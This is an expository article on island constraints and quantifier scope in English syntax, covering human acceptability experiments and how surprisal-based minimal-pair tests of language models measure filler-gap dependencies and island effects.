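# Testing next-token language models against island constraints and quantifier scope

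## Islands, quantifier scope and next-token models

English speakers can ask about almost any part of a sentence by putting a word such as "what" or "who" at the front. "What did Mary say that John bought?" is an ordinary question, but "What did Mary wonder who bought?" sounds wrong to most speakers, even though they can work out what it means. Linguists call the regions that block such questions islands. A second set of limits applies to sentences that contain two words such as "every" and "a", which speakers can interpret in only some of the ways that logic would allow. Generative linguists, who describe a language by explicit rules that produce its sentences, treat both sets of limits as central evidence about what speakers know. Researchers now also use them to test language models, the systems behind chatbots, which start with no grammar and learn from text.

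### From a short question to an island

The statement "She bought a lamp" has an object after the verb. The question "What did she buy?" has no object there, but hearers take "what" to stand for the thing she bought. Linguists call the empty position a gap and mark it with an underscore, as in "What did she buy _?" They call "what" the filler, a phrase that stands away from the position where hearers interpret it. The link between the filler and the gap is a filler-gap dependency. Relative clauses also contain one, as in "the lamp which she bought _".

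The filler and the gap can stand several clauses apart:

- What did she buy _?
- What did Tom say that she bought _?
- What did Ann think that Tom said that she bought _?

A speaker could go on adding clauses. For Ross (1967), in *Constraints on Variables in Syntax*, the doctoral thesis that introduced the term "island", this unlimited reach was the most striking fact about syntax. It also creates a problem, because a rule that links "what" to a gap at any distance yields questions that nobody accepts:

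- *What did Mary wonder who bought _?

The asterisk marks a sentence that speakers reject. Nothing is wrong with the corresponding statement, "Mary wondered who bought the lamp". The trouble arises only when the gap is inside the embedded question and its filler is outside. An embedded question, such as a clause beginning with "who" or "whether", is therefore a wh-island, and an island in general is a part of a sentence that cannot normally contain a gap linked to a filler outside it. (The word "normally" covers a good deal: acceptability comes in degrees, and some researchers trace islands to memory or to the flow of information rather than to grammar.)

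### Ross's catalogue

Noam Chomsky, who supervised the thesis, had already proposed a general limit, the A-over-A principle. Under this principle, when one noun phrase sits inside another, a rule that moves noun phrases can move only the larger one. Ross showed that the principle rules out some acceptable sentences and allows some unacceptable ones. It wrongly rules out reports "which the government prescribes the height of the lettering on the covers of _", where the gap is inside three nested noun phrases. It also fails to rule out "*The lute which Henry plays _ and sings madrigals is warped", where the gap is in a verb phrase. Ross replaced the principle with several narrower constraints.

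The first constraint concerns complex noun phrases, which consist of a noun and a clause attached to it. Ross compared "The hat which I believed that Otto was wearing _ is red", which is fine, with "*The hat which I believed the claim that Otto was wearing _ is red", which differs only in adding "the claim". Relative clauses behave the same way, as in "*Who does Phineas know a girl who is jealous of _?" Ross found the same contrast in Japanese and proposed the constraint as a universal of language, though he admitted that it had exceptions. Many speakers half accept "The money which I am making the claim that the company squandered _", but not with "discussing" in place of "making".

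Coordinate structures are a second kind of island. English speakers can't turn "He will put the chair between some table and some sofa" into "*What sofa will he put the chair between some table and _?" A filler can have a gap inside a coordination only if it has one in every part, as in "What did Mary buy _ and Sue sell _?" Linguists call this pattern across-the-board movement.

Clauses that serve as subjects are a third. "The teacher who the reporters expected that the principal would fire _" is good, but "*the teacher who that the principal would fire _ was expected by the reporters" is not. Here Ross had to deal with an objection from the linguist George Lakoff. A clause in the middle of a sentence is awkward in any case, so perhaps no island is needed to explain the effect. Ross answered with two phrases that share the awkward clause:

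- *the hat which that I brought _ seemed strange to the nurse
- ?the nurse who that I brought this hat seemed strange to _

The second phrase is clumsy but understandable. The first, which has its gap inside the subject clause, seemed completely unacceptable to Ross. The two are equally awkward, so the position of the gap must explain the difference in acceptability. Japanese allows the equivalent of the first phrase, so Ross classified this constraint as one that a language may or may not have.

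Two kinds of island that figure heavily in later work are not among Ross's constraints. Later linguists added the adjunct island, a clause that gives a reason, time or condition. For example, "Mary left because John bought a drum" has no acceptable counterpart "*What did Mary leave because John bought _?" The second kind is the wh-island, which researchers have tested in language models more often than any other island. Chomsky had proposed a ban on questioning out of embedded questions, but Ross found the judgments mixed. He thought "a book which I can't figure out how to read _" sounded more or less acceptable but rejected "*What did he wonder where John put _?", and he concluded that the ban was partly true and needed a weaker form.

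### Chomsky's account: short steps and boundaries

Ross expected the constraints to prove wrong in major ways and called for broader ones. In *On WH-Movement* (1977), Chomsky derived two of the islands from a single limit on movement. Movement is an operation in the grammar. The rules first build the sentence with "what" in object position and then place "what" at the front.

The account has two parts. Every clause has a position at its front edge, before the subject, and one question word can land there. The second part is a condition called subjacency: a single movement may not cross two bounding nodes. The bounding nodes (Chomsky's own term is "cyclic nodes") are the noun phrase, NP, and the clause without its edge, S. In schematic form, no phrase can go in one step from Y to X in

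X … [α … [β … Y … ] … ]

if α and β are both bounding nodes.

A good long question obeys the condition because "what" travels in short steps. Its starting structure is

edge 1 [S Tom said edge 2 [S she bought what ] ]

"What" first moves to edge 2, crossing the lower S, and then to edge 1, crossing the upper S. Each step crosses one bounding node, and a longer sentence only adds more such steps.

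Now take the wh-island:

edge 1 [S Mary wondered edge 2 [S who bought what ] ]

1. The embedded clause is a question, so "who" moves to edge 2.
2. "What" cannot land at edge 2, because "who" occupies it.
3. The only free landing place is edge 1. To reach it from inside the lower clause, "what" must cross the lower S and the upper S in one movement, which subjacency forbids.

There are two ways around this, and the theory has to rule out both. First, "what" might pass through edge 2 before "who" gets there, with "who" then filling the vacated place. The strict cycle prevents this, because once the rules have begun to apply to the larger clause, they may not go back and change only the smaller one. Second, "who" might never move, since it is the subject and the word order would be the same either way. To exclude this, Chomsky relied on a separate condition that stops "what" from moving past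 a higher "who", which is needed anyway to rule out "*I remember what who saw". Subjacency therefore doesn't derive the wh-island on its own. It explains complex noun phrases more directly. In "*What did you hear the claim that she bought _?", "what" can reach the edge of the that-clause, but a noun phrase has no such landing place, so the next step crosses both the NP and the main S.

An earlier version, from 1973, reached the same result for wh-islands differently. *Conditions* (2006), David Pesetsky's lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that the bounding node was then the whole clause, including its edge, so a direct move from the lower clause to edge 1 crossed only one boundary and subjacency allowed it. A separate ban on leaving a tensed clause except through its edge excluded the move. Infinitives have no tense, so Chomsky needed a further condition for infinitival questions.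 Speakers' judgments differ on exactly these questions, and Pesetsky's notes mark "What crimes does the FBI know how to solve _?" as acceptable to some speakers, much as Ross had found.

The best argument that islands limit movement, rather than what people can sensibly ask, is that the same boundaries appear wherever there is a gap and disappear when a pronoun takes its place. Speakers accept "This book, I asked Bill to get his students to read _" and reject "*This book, I wonder who read _", though neither is a question. Hebrew relative clauses can contain either a gap or a pronoun. Those with a gap obey island constraints, while those with a pronoun allow the equivalent of "I saw the man that you gave me the book that he wrote it", where the pronoun for "the man" is inside a complex noun phrase. Both types have the same kind of meaning, so Chomsky attributed the difference to movement.

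Subjacency does not cover every island in the catalogue. In the sentence about Henry's lute, "which" crosses only one S, so coordination still needs its own constraint. Subjects also needed one. The 1973 paper used a special condition to exclude "*Who did stories about _ terrify John?", whereas Ross had accepted "Of which cars were the hoods damaged by the explosion?", where the question phrase also comes from inside a subject. The choice of verb matters too. "*What did John quip that Mary wore _?" is bad, but the same question with "say" is good, a difference that Chomsky could describe but not explain. Chomsky also insisted that a list of sentences cannot by itself confirm or refute subjacency. The condition applies to rules, so a sentence counts for or against it only once a linguist has said which rule produced it.

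In 1986 Chomsky's *Barriers* replaced the fixed list of bounding nodes with a definition that depends on where a phrase sits in the sentence. In 1990 Luigi Rizzi's relativized minimality attributed the wh-island to the nearer question word that intervenes between the filler and its gap. In the current theory of phases, the grammar closes off each part of a sentence once that part is complete, and only material at its edge can still move.

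### Quantifier scope

"Every", "a", "some" and "no" are quantifiers, words that indicate how many things a description applies to. A sentence with two quantified phrases can have two meanings even when none of its words is ambiguous. A standard example is "A student read every book".

On one reading there is a single student who read all the books:

∃x (student(x) ∧ ∀y (book(y) → read(x, y)))

On the other, each book had some student who read it, possibly a different one each time:

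∀y (book(y) → ∃x (student(x) ∧ read(x, y)))

The symbol ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y". The outer quantifier has wide scope, and the choice made for the inner one can depend on it. The first formula keeps the order of the words, so linguists call that reading surface scope. The second reverses the order and gives inverse scope. If one student read every book, then every book had a reader, so the inverse reading is true whenever the surface reading is. The two readings can be told apart by a case where only the inverse reading is true, such as three books and three students who each read a different one.

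Linguists hold that syntax limits which readings a sentence can have. "A student met someone who had read every book" does not readily mean that for each book, a possibly different student met someone who had read it. "Every book" seems unable to take scope outside the relative clause, which makes that clause a scope island. Relative clauses are also islands for fillers such as question words. Chomsky treated question words as quantifiers, so "Who did John see?" amounts to "for which x, x a person, John saw x", with the variable x in the position of the gap. On this view, a question and a sentence with "every" both link an operator to a position further inside the sentence, so it is reasonable to ask whether the same boundaries restrict both.

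### Learning from text alone

Linguists have used such limits to support the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Children hear questions across one clause and sometimes across two or three, and the simplest generalisation from these would be that one can question anything. Nobody tells them that "*What did Mary wonder who bought _?" is impossible, and they might never hear it only because no one had occasion to ask. C. L. Baker raised a similar difficulty about obligatory rules. The evidence that a rule is obligatory is typically an ungrammatical sentence, which examples of good sentences cannot supply. Yet speakers grow up to reject island violations. According to the argument, they know more than their input warrants, so part of the knowledge must come from an innate bias. The argument depends on how much information the input contains, and on whether a general-purpose learner could treat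 the steady absence of a pattern as evidence against it.

A language model is a learner whose input researchers can, at least in principle, inspect. In the sense that matters here it is a next-token model: a system trained to give each possible next word or word piece (a token) a probability, given the preceding text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions,

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

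where P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. During training, the system makes a prediction at each position in a large body of text, and a procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Formally, training reduces the sum of −log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) over the text, and the same quantity for a single word, its surprisal, is what most tests measure.

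This procedure includes no explicit information about clauses, edges, gaps or scope. The text has no tree diagrams and, except in any linguistics textbooks it includes, no asterisks marking unacceptable sentences. A model can still learn part of the pattern from word sequences. An object usually follows "Did she buy", whereas after "What did she buy" the sentence often ends or continues with a word like "yesterday". A model that has learned this difference has learned something about fillers and gaps. Researchers can then test whether it predicts a gap less strongly inside an island, as it should if its predictions follow the judgments of English speakers. Scope is harder to test this way because "A student read every book" has the same words on both readings.

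## Establishing what speakers accept

Ross and Chomsky relied on their own judgment and that of colleagues to decide which sentences to star as unacceptable. These judgments were enough to discover islands but not to measure their effect. In "*What do you wonder whether John bought _?" the filler is far from its gap, and the embedded clause is a question, which is harder to interpret than a plain statement. Either property might make a sentence sound worse even without an island constraint. Before comparing a language model with English speakers, researchers need to know how much of the speakers' dislike remains after accounting for such properties.

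### Subtracting the ordinary costs

In *A test of the relation between working memory capacity and syntactic island effects*, Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips (2012) measured the remainder with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the values of two properties, here dependency length and the structure of the embedded clause. The gap is either in the main clause next to the filler (short) or in the embedded clause (long), and the embedded clause is either an ordinary "that" clause or an island. Sprouse, Caponigro and colleagues (2016) used the same design in *Experimental syntax and the variation of island effects in English and Italian*, and their "whether" sentences illustrate it.

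| Dependency | Embedded clause | Sentence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | "that" | Who _ thinks that John bought a car? | 0.90 |
| long | "that" | What do you think that John bought _? | 0.75 |
| short | "whether" | Who _ wonders whether John bought a car? | 0.80 |
| long | "whether" | *What do you wonder whether John bought _? | −0.50 |

Participants rate each sentence from 1 to 7. Researchers convert each rating to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that participant's average, so that they can compare strict and generous raters. In the 2016 experiment, the island violation averaged about −0.5. The other three ratings in the table are round figures chosen to illustrate the arithmetic.

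With a short dependency, "whether" costs 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. With a long one it costs 0.75 − (−0.50) = 1.25. The island effect is the difference between these differences:

1.25 − 0.10 = 1.15

The same number comes from starting with the best sentence's rating and subtracting the effect of each factor. The long dependency lowers the rating by 0.15 and the "whether" clause lowers it by 0.10, so a sentence with both should score 0.65. It scores −0.50, which is 1.15 lower. A difference of zero would mean that the two effects add up. The subtraction also removes influences that nobody thought to control. If people dislike the verb "wonder", for example, the ratings of both "whether" sentences fall by the same amount, which cancels out. The method assumes that equal steps on the rating scale represent equal differences in acceptability. If raters compress one end of the scale, two separate effects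 can look like an island effect.

In a 2016 study, English speakers rated phrases like "the client who the secretary worries if the lawyer insults _" low, at about −0.75. The length of the dependency and the "if" clause together accounted for the whole drop, so the island effect was 0.01. A second group of participants gave the same result. A linguist who didn't subtract those two effects would naturally take the low rating for an adjunct island. Adjunct clauses did, however, produce an island effect in questions.

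### How strong wh-islands are, and for whom

With "what" as the filler, "whether" clauses had an island effect of about 1.15 in the 2016 experiments, slightly larger than the 1.05 for complex noun phrases such as "the statement that Jeff baked _". Wh-islands are therefore not weak when the filler is a bare question word, but they are easier to weaken than some other islands. When the researchers replaced "what" with phrases like "which car", the effect fell to about 0.6 for "whether" clauses and about 0.5 for complex noun phrases. Ratings of the violations rose from about −0.5 to near zero, roughly the middle of each participant's range, while ratings of the other sentences hardly changed. Subject and adjunct islands showed no such improvement.

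Linguists call this the contrast between weak islands, which block some fillers more than others, and strong islands, which block them all. Villata and Sprouse (2023) compared "who" or "what" with phrases such as "which dish" in 11 weak and 9 strong islands, and argued that only a property of the grammar could explain why such phrases partly improve weak islands. They develop Rizzi's relativized minimality by proposing that a word such as "whether" interferes more with a filler the more alike the two are. "Which dish" contains a noun, so it is less like "whether" than "what" is, and "whether" interferes with it less.

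Infinitival clauses also weaken wh-islands, at least in linguists' own judgments, which are mixed for gaps after phrases like "how to solve". The expected judgment is much less certain for a test built from such sentences than for one built from "*What do you wonder whether John bought _?"

Differences between individuals are harder to measure. Researchers can calculate an island effect for each participant, but in the 2012 study some of these effects were below zero, as if the island had helped. No theory of islands predicts that, so part of the spread must be noise. In the 2016 experiments, each person's score for one type of island depended on only eight ratings, two for each kind of sentence. Ratings of island violations can also rise once people have seen many of them, so each participant saw only two types of island.

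A yes-or-no task hides most of this variation. *The Role of Individual Differences in the Acceptability of Island Violations* (Aldosari, 2015) describes a 1991 experiment by Johnson and Newport in which people marked each sentence they heard as fine or not. Native English speakers rejected 97% of the island violations, which included wh-islands, and 10% of the good sentences. On a seven-point scale, speakers rate some violations far worse than others, but yes-or-no figures like these make the boundary look almost absolute.

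### Is it memory?

A sentence can be unacceptable without breaking any rule of grammar. The linguist Dan Michel gives the example "The dog the rat the cat ate scared ran". The rules of English allow it (the cat ate the rat, which had scared the dog, which ran), but it is too much for a hearer's memory. In 1993 Robert Kluender and Marta Kutas argued that islands are unacceptable for a similar reason. On hearing "who" at the start of a question, a listener holds it in memory and looks for a gap. At the start of an embedded clause, the listener must also deal with whatever word introduces that clause, and some of these words demand more than others:

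- Who isn't he sure that the TA explained it to _ in lab?
- ?Who isn't he sure if the TA explained it to _ in lab?
- *Who isn't he sure what the TA explained _ to _ in lab?

"That" introduces a statement, "if" presents it as a possibility, and "what" makes the listener keep track of a second item. Acceptability falls in the same order. If both tasks draw on one limited store of memory, doing them together can add more difficulty than the sum of their separate effects, so this account also predicts the pattern in the table. The factorial score establishes that there is an effect to explain, but it does not show whether the cause is a grammatical constraint or overloaded memory.

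Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips therefore tested whether people with more memory show smaller island effects, as they should if islands exhaust memory. The study included more than 300 native speakers of English and covered "whether" clauses, complex noun phrases, subjects and adjuncts. In the first experiment, as Aldosari describes it, 142 people rated sentences on the seven-point scale, then heard the same eight words in ten different orders and recalled each list. All four types of island produced an island effect, but recall explained at most 6% of the variation between people. In the second experiment, participants rated each sentence against a reference sentence worth 100. They took the recall test and a second test, in which they had to spot letters that matched the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier. Neither test explained more than 4% of the variation.

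Hofmeister, Staum Casasanto and Sag (2012), in *How do individual cognitive differences relate to acceptability judgments?*, replied that the study had dismissed relationships it had found. When negative island scores were excluded, three of the four island types in the first experiment showed a statistically significant relationship in the predicted direction. They also objected that the two tests measure simple recall rather than working memory, the ability to hold information while doing something else. They added that the violations, with vague fillers and no context, might have been too hard for even the best memory to help.

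The first objection is somewhat weaker against the second experiment, where only adjunct islands showed any relationship with memory. People who did better on the recall test had larger island effects, the opposite of the prediction, while people who did better on the letter test had smaller ones. Aldosari addressed the complaint about the tests by using operation span, in which people memorise items while solving arithmetic problems. Operation span scores also did not predict the size of island effects, either in 82 native speakers or in 72 learners whose first language was Najdi Arabic. These results make a large role for memory unlikely but do not exclude a small one, because noise in each person's island score limits how strong any correlation can be.

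The evidence from "which" phrases is less clear than either side has suggested. Philip Hofmeister and Ivan Sag (2010) had people read sentences like "Who did Albert learn whether they dismissed _ after the annual review?" one piece at a time. When "which employee" replaced "who", participants read the words after "dismissed" faster, as fast as in a sentence with no island, and rated the violations as more acceptable. Hofmeister and Sag reasoned that a more detailed filler is easier to retrieve from memory at the gap, and that a purely grammatical ban should apply equally however detailed the filler is.

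Grant Goodall (2015) then tested good sentences too. "Which of the cars" improved them as much as it improved island violations. Goodall took this as evidence against the memory account, which predicts that easier retrieval should help most where the load is greatest. In the 2016 experiments, however, the benefit was larger for "whether" clauses and complex noun phrases than for good sentences. By Goodall's reasoning, this should support the memory account, but Sprouse and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a general aid to processing should also help good sentences. A bigger problem for the memory account is that "which" phrases did not improve subject and adjunct islands, where listeners also have to retrieve a filler.

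Reading experiments offer another way to separate grammar from difficulty. Colin Phillips (2006) used sentences in which a gap inside the subject becomes acceptable because a second gap follows outside it, as in "What did the attempt to repair _ ultimately damage _?" The first gap, called a parasitic gap, is acceptable here with the infinitive "to repair", but not when the subject contains a tensed verb. Phillips had people read about either "which schools" or "which high school students", followed by "the proposal to expand". One can expand schools but not students, so readers who try to put a gap after "expand" should slow down when the filler is "students". They slowed down with the infinitive, but not when the subject contained the tensed verb "expanded". Readers evidently can look for a gap inside an island, and they do so where the grammar might permit one. If the island had just overwhelmed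 them, they should have given up in both cases.

### Is it what the sentence takes for granted?

Chomsky could not explain why a question sounds worse with "quip" than with "say". Researchers who trace islands to the flow of information argue that a speaker who chooses "quip" draws attention to the manner of speaking and leaves what was said in the background, whereas a question puts its filler in the foreground. It is odd to put the same information in both the background and the foreground. Nomi Erteschik-Shir proposed an account of this kind in 1973. In 2008 Ben Ambridge and Adele Goldberg reported that questions became less acceptable in proportion to how far the verb pushed its clause into the background. Other researchers later failed to replicate this. They found that acceptability fell when the verb was one that seldom takes such a clause and also when the sentence was a question,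 and that these two effects were additive.

The idea has since gained wider support. In *The discourse functions of grammatical constructions explain an enduring syntactic puzzle*, a study with 680 participants, Cuneo and Goldberg (2023) collected acceptability ratings for many constructions and used separate tasks to measure how far each one backgrounds its contents. The loss in acceptability from turning a statement into a question had absolute correlations of 0.70 and 0.52 with the two measures of backgrounding. Squaring these figures shows that backgrounding could account for about half of the differences between constructions on the first measure and a quarter on the second. The relationship is substantial, but it doesn't establish the cause. A grammatical boundary could explain both the backgrounding and the loss in acceptability, if languages tend to put background information in the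 same positions that block movement.

Abeillé, Hemforth and colleagues (2020) argued in *Extraction from subjects* that subjects should be islands in questions but not in relative clauses. On their account, a question focuses attention on its filler, which creates a conflict when the filler comes from the subject, because subjects usually contain background information. A relative clause only adds a description, so it creates no such conflict. In French, they found that a gap inside a subject was easier than one inside an object in relative clauses, but harder in questions. English showed a similar contrast when the preposition moved along with the filler, as in "the novel of which the first page shocked the critics". When the preposition stayed behind, as in "which the first page of shocked the critics", subjects behaved like islands in both constructions.

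Cartner, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Subject islands do not reduce to construction-specific discourse function*, answered with three large rating experiments on questions, relative clauses and topicalization, the construction in "That guy, Mariella invited a friend of _ to the party". A topic is something already under discussion, so the discourse account predicts no conflict when it comes from inside a subject. The experiments compared a gap inside a subject with one inside an object:

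- *Which crime did Stephanie explain the investigator of _ had already questioned the driver?
- Which car did Stephanie explain the investigator had already questioned the driver of _?

Longer phrases and moved phrases both lower ratings, and these costs may differ between subjects and objects. For each position, the researchers therefore calculated

extra cost = L − (C + M)

where L is the loss in rating caused by a gap inside the phrase, C is the loss from making the phrase longer ("the investigator of the crime" rather than "the investigator"), and M is the loss from moving a short phrase as a whole. The subject-island effect is the extra cost for subjects minus the extra cost for objects. All three constructions showed it. Overall ratings varied a good deal from one construction to another, but the size of the effect was nearly constant.

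This is strong evidence that the discourse role of a question does not by itself create subject islands. The result for topicalization is especially useful because Abeillé and colleagues had not tested it. But the new experiments used only sentences that left the preposition behind, and the 2020 study had also found islands in relative clauses of that kind. The new results do not explain the contrast that appeared in English when the preposition moved too. They also do not rule out Cuneo and Goldberg's version, which treats every filler as prominent and so predicts similar effects across constructions.

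Schütze, Sprouse and Caponigro (2015) list facts that any replacement for a syntactic constraint would have to explain, including differences between languages, the appearance of islands in many constructions, and the improvement when a pronoun fills the gap. A syntactic account explains the effect of the pronoun well but has difficulty with English relative clauses. Adjunct island effects disappeared in these clauses in the factorial experiments, although questions and relative clauses are supposed to involve the same movement. For wh-islands, the most plausible reading of the evidence is that grammar sets a real boundary and the choice of filler changes how bad a violation sounds.

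### What children do

Asking a four-year-old for a rating on a seven-point scale is hopeless, so researchers tell stories and ask questions about them. Jill de Villiers, Thomas Roeper and Anne Vainikka published an influential study of this kind in 1990, with children between about three and six years old. In one story a boy falls from a tree in the afternoon and tells his father about it in the bath that evening. The experimenter then asks one of two questions:

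- When did the boy say he hurt himself?
- When did the boy say how he hurt himself?

The first question has two correct answers. "In the bath" gives the time when he spoke, and "in the afternoon" gives the time of the injury. Children gave both. They rarely answered the second question with the time of the injury, which would require linking "when" to a position inside the clause that begins with "how". They made such a link more readily in questions like "Who did the girl ask how to help?", where the filler is the object of an infinitive, a case many adults also tolerate.

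By this age, children already treat some embedded questions as barriers. But the task shows only which meaning they choose, not whether they find the other one impossible. A child could also choose the shorter link because the longer one is difficult. Unlike adults, children sometimes mistakenly answered the second question word, explaining how the boy hurt himself when the experimenter had asked when he said it. Their knowledge of questions was still incomplete, even though it already included something like a wh-island. The age at which it appears doesn't show where it came from, because a three-year-old has heard a great many questions.

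### Choosing a target for a model

A test of a language model on islands can check only whether the model shows an island effect, or also whether the effect is the right size. The model passes the first test if it scores a gap inside an island lower than the ordinary difficulty of the sentence would predict. To pass the second, it must also match the sizes of the effects, so that the effect of a "whether" clause shrinks by about half when "which car" replaces "what". A model with equally large effects for both fillers would pass the first test and fail the second. For either test, a low score for a single sentence is not enough. A model that assigns a low probability to "the client who the secretary worries if the lawyer insults _" matches the raters' low ratings, but those ratings showed no island effect.

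The choice of sentences partly determines the result. Clauses with "whether", clauses with "who" and infinitives with "how to" are all embedded questions, but speakers reject gaps in some more strongly than in others. Ratings of gaps in coordinations are also graded. The safest items for a first test have a bare filler and a tensed clause, and come in matched sets of four so that the effects of individual words cancel out. Sentences with "which" phrases or infinitives are better for testing whether a model reproduces finer differences, but only if the tester has human ratings for those same sentences.

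Finally, the tester has to choose whose judgments to use. The 2016 English ratings came from adults living in the United States who had grown up there with English-speaking parents. Norwegian speakers accept some gaps in embedded questions that these raters would reject, and individual English speakers disagree about "how to solve _". An average rating is a reasonable standard for a model trained on text by millions of writers, though it may not describe any single speaker's grammar. For a model trained on a child's amount of language, children's answers to questions about stories are a fairer comparison than adult ratings, because children may not meet the adult standard.

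## Turning word probabilities into a test

A language model assigns probabilities to words instead of rating sentences as people do, so researchers have to work out how these probabilities relate to acceptability. The simplest approach is to treat an improbable sentence as a bad one. Chomsky argued in 1957 that probability could not separate good sentences from bad ones. Results from modern models have refuted only part of his argument.

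### Chomsky's objection

In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky compared two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, but speakers recognise the first as a grammatical sentence. Chomsky assumed that neither had ever occurred in English, and he expected any statistical model to rule out both as equally remote from English. He also predicted that if someone ranked strings of the same length by their statistical closeness to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be mixed throughout the list.

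Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, tried such examples on a neural network trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They measured surprisal, which is high when a word is unexpected:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

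The network gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a surprisal of 78 bits and its reversal 100. The 22-bit difference makes the grammatical sentence about four million times more probable, so the network did not rate the two as equally remote from English. But the sentence is so famous that it may have appeared in the training text. Wilcox and colleagues therefore added their own pair, "Round excitement painted seven attitudes" and "*Painted attitudes excitement round seven", which scored 87 and 88. The grammatical sentence was again more probable, but only by a factor of two.

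Chomsky's prediction about the ranking has held up better. The same network gave "*Snails died the old" a surprisal of 59 and "The ancient crustaceans expired" 70. The ungrammatical string was about 2,000 times more probable because its words are more common. Length also affects the comparison, since every additional word adds to the total surprisal. No cut-off on raw probability could separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so only a finite number of strings can be more probable than any given ungrammatical string to which the model assigns a nonzero probability. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, so nearly all of them must be less probable than that string.

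### Why matched sentences help

Probability can still be informative when two sentences differ in grammaticality and in little else. Linguists call these a minimal pair. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why such pairs should work. On their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely people are to express its message and on whether they do so without a grammatical error. Take a grammatical sentence s with the message m, and an ungrammatical string s′ that looks like a failed attempt to express the same message. If ε is the small probability of an error, then approximately

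log P(s) = log P(m)

log P(s′) = log P(m) + log ε + c

where c is a roughly constant term that allows for the number of different errors a speaker could make. Subtracting one line from the other removes log P(m), and with it the effects of an unusual topic or rare words. What remains is the cost of the error.

The argument works only if the messages match. A model might give "*He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people refer to someone as "he" far more often than they mention anyone called Cordelia. That would not show that the model is insensitive to the error.

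Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. The researchers then pooled the English sentences and compared randomly chosen grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Even with corrections for length and word frequency, the grammatical sentence scored higher at most 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Pairing therefore gave a modest advantage in these figures. The difference in probability within a pair also tended to be larger when people's ratings of the two sentences were further apart.

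White and Arase (2026) provide a direct check on whether pairing removes the effect of word frequency. In *FreqBLiMP*, they rebuilt BLiMP, a widely used set of English minimal pairs covering 67 grammatical patterns, with common, rare and very rare words. Sentences with rarer words were much less probable, as expected, but accuracy on the pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the common and the very rare words, depending on the model. The main exceptions were pairs that depend on knowing a particular word. To choose "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" over its ungrammatical counterpart with "lolled", the model must have learned that people lug things but do not loll them. Accuracy on pairs of this type fell by 14 points on average. This matters for islands because a missing object is noticeable only after a verb that needs one, so a model could fail a test built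 on rare verbs for reasons unrelated to fillers.

### Four sentences for one dependency

Wilcox and colleagues control for wording more strictly, by measuring exactly the same words in two different contexts. Their basic test uses sets of four sentences like these:

- We know what the lion devoured _ yesterday.
- *We know that the lion devoured _ yesterday.
- *We know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday.
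- We know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday.

In this 2×2 design, each sentence has either "what" or "that", and either a gap or a filled object. The model's input omits the underscores. In the sentences with a gap, researchers measure the surprisal of "yesterday", the word that shows the object is missing. A model that has learned how fillers work should assign "yesterday" a much higher probability in the "what" sentence than in the "that" sentence. The verb must be one like "devour" that requires an object, since "We know that the lion ate yesterday" is grammatical without one.

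In the other two sentences, researchers measure the surprisal of "the gazelle". The word "what" should raise it, because a filler creates an expectation of a gap, but an object appears there instead. People show the same effect in reading experiments, and psycholinguists call it the filled-gap effect.

The change in surprisal when "what" replaces "that" is the wh-effect:

wh-effect = S(after "what") − S(after "that")

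It should be negative at a gap and positive at a filled object. The measured words are identical in both contexts, so neither comparison depends on their length or frequency.

There is also a reason why a single word such as "yesterday" can measure something as abstract as the expectation of a gap. After "devoured", its probability is roughly

P("yesterday" | context) = P(gap | context) × P("yesterday" | gap)

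The last factor reflects how often writers continue with "yesterday" rather than, for example, "last night". It should be about the same after "what" and "that", so it cancels:

S(after "that") − S(after "what") = log₂ [P(gap | "what") / P(gap | "that")]

A difference of 5 bits therefore means that the model assigns a gap 2⁵, or 32, times more probability after "what". For this comparison, a larger number is closer to human grammar, which allows almost no gaps of this kind without a filler. The same does not hold for the filled object, because "We know what the lion devoured the gazelle next to _" is grammatical. A model could have learned the dependency perfectly and still give "the gazelle" a fairly low surprisal after "what".

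### Adding an island

To test an island, researchers write two versions of the same four sentences, a control and one with the island. The control might begin "We know what Ann said that the lion devoured", and the island version "We know what Ann wondered whether the lion devoured". The surprisals below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Embedded clause | Words measured | After "what" | After "that" | wh-effect |
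|---|---|---|---|---|
| control | "yesterday" after a gap | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| control | "the gazelle" | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| island | "yesterday" after a gap | 11 | 12 | −1 |
| island | "the gazelle" | 8 | 8 | 0 |

For each type of clause, the interaction is the wh-effect at the filled object minus the wh-effect at the gap:

control: 2 − (−5) = 7 bits

island: 0 − (−1) = 1 bit

Working by columns gives the same result. In the control, the gap's surprisal is 4 bits lower than the object's after "what" but 3 bits higher after "that", so the filler increases the preference for a gap by 7 bits. Researchers also call the score a difference-in-differences because it subtracts one of these differences from the other.

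The island effect is the amount by which the island reduces the interaction, here 7 − 1 = 6 bits. The island weakens the wh-effect by 4 bits at the gap and by 2 bits at the object. The surprisal of "yesterday" after "what" also rises by 6 bits, from 5 to 11, but the match is a coincidence. Surprisal after "that" rises by 2 bits, from 10 to 12, so 2 of the 6 bits after "what" reflect the general difficulty of the "whether" clause rather than a blocked filler.

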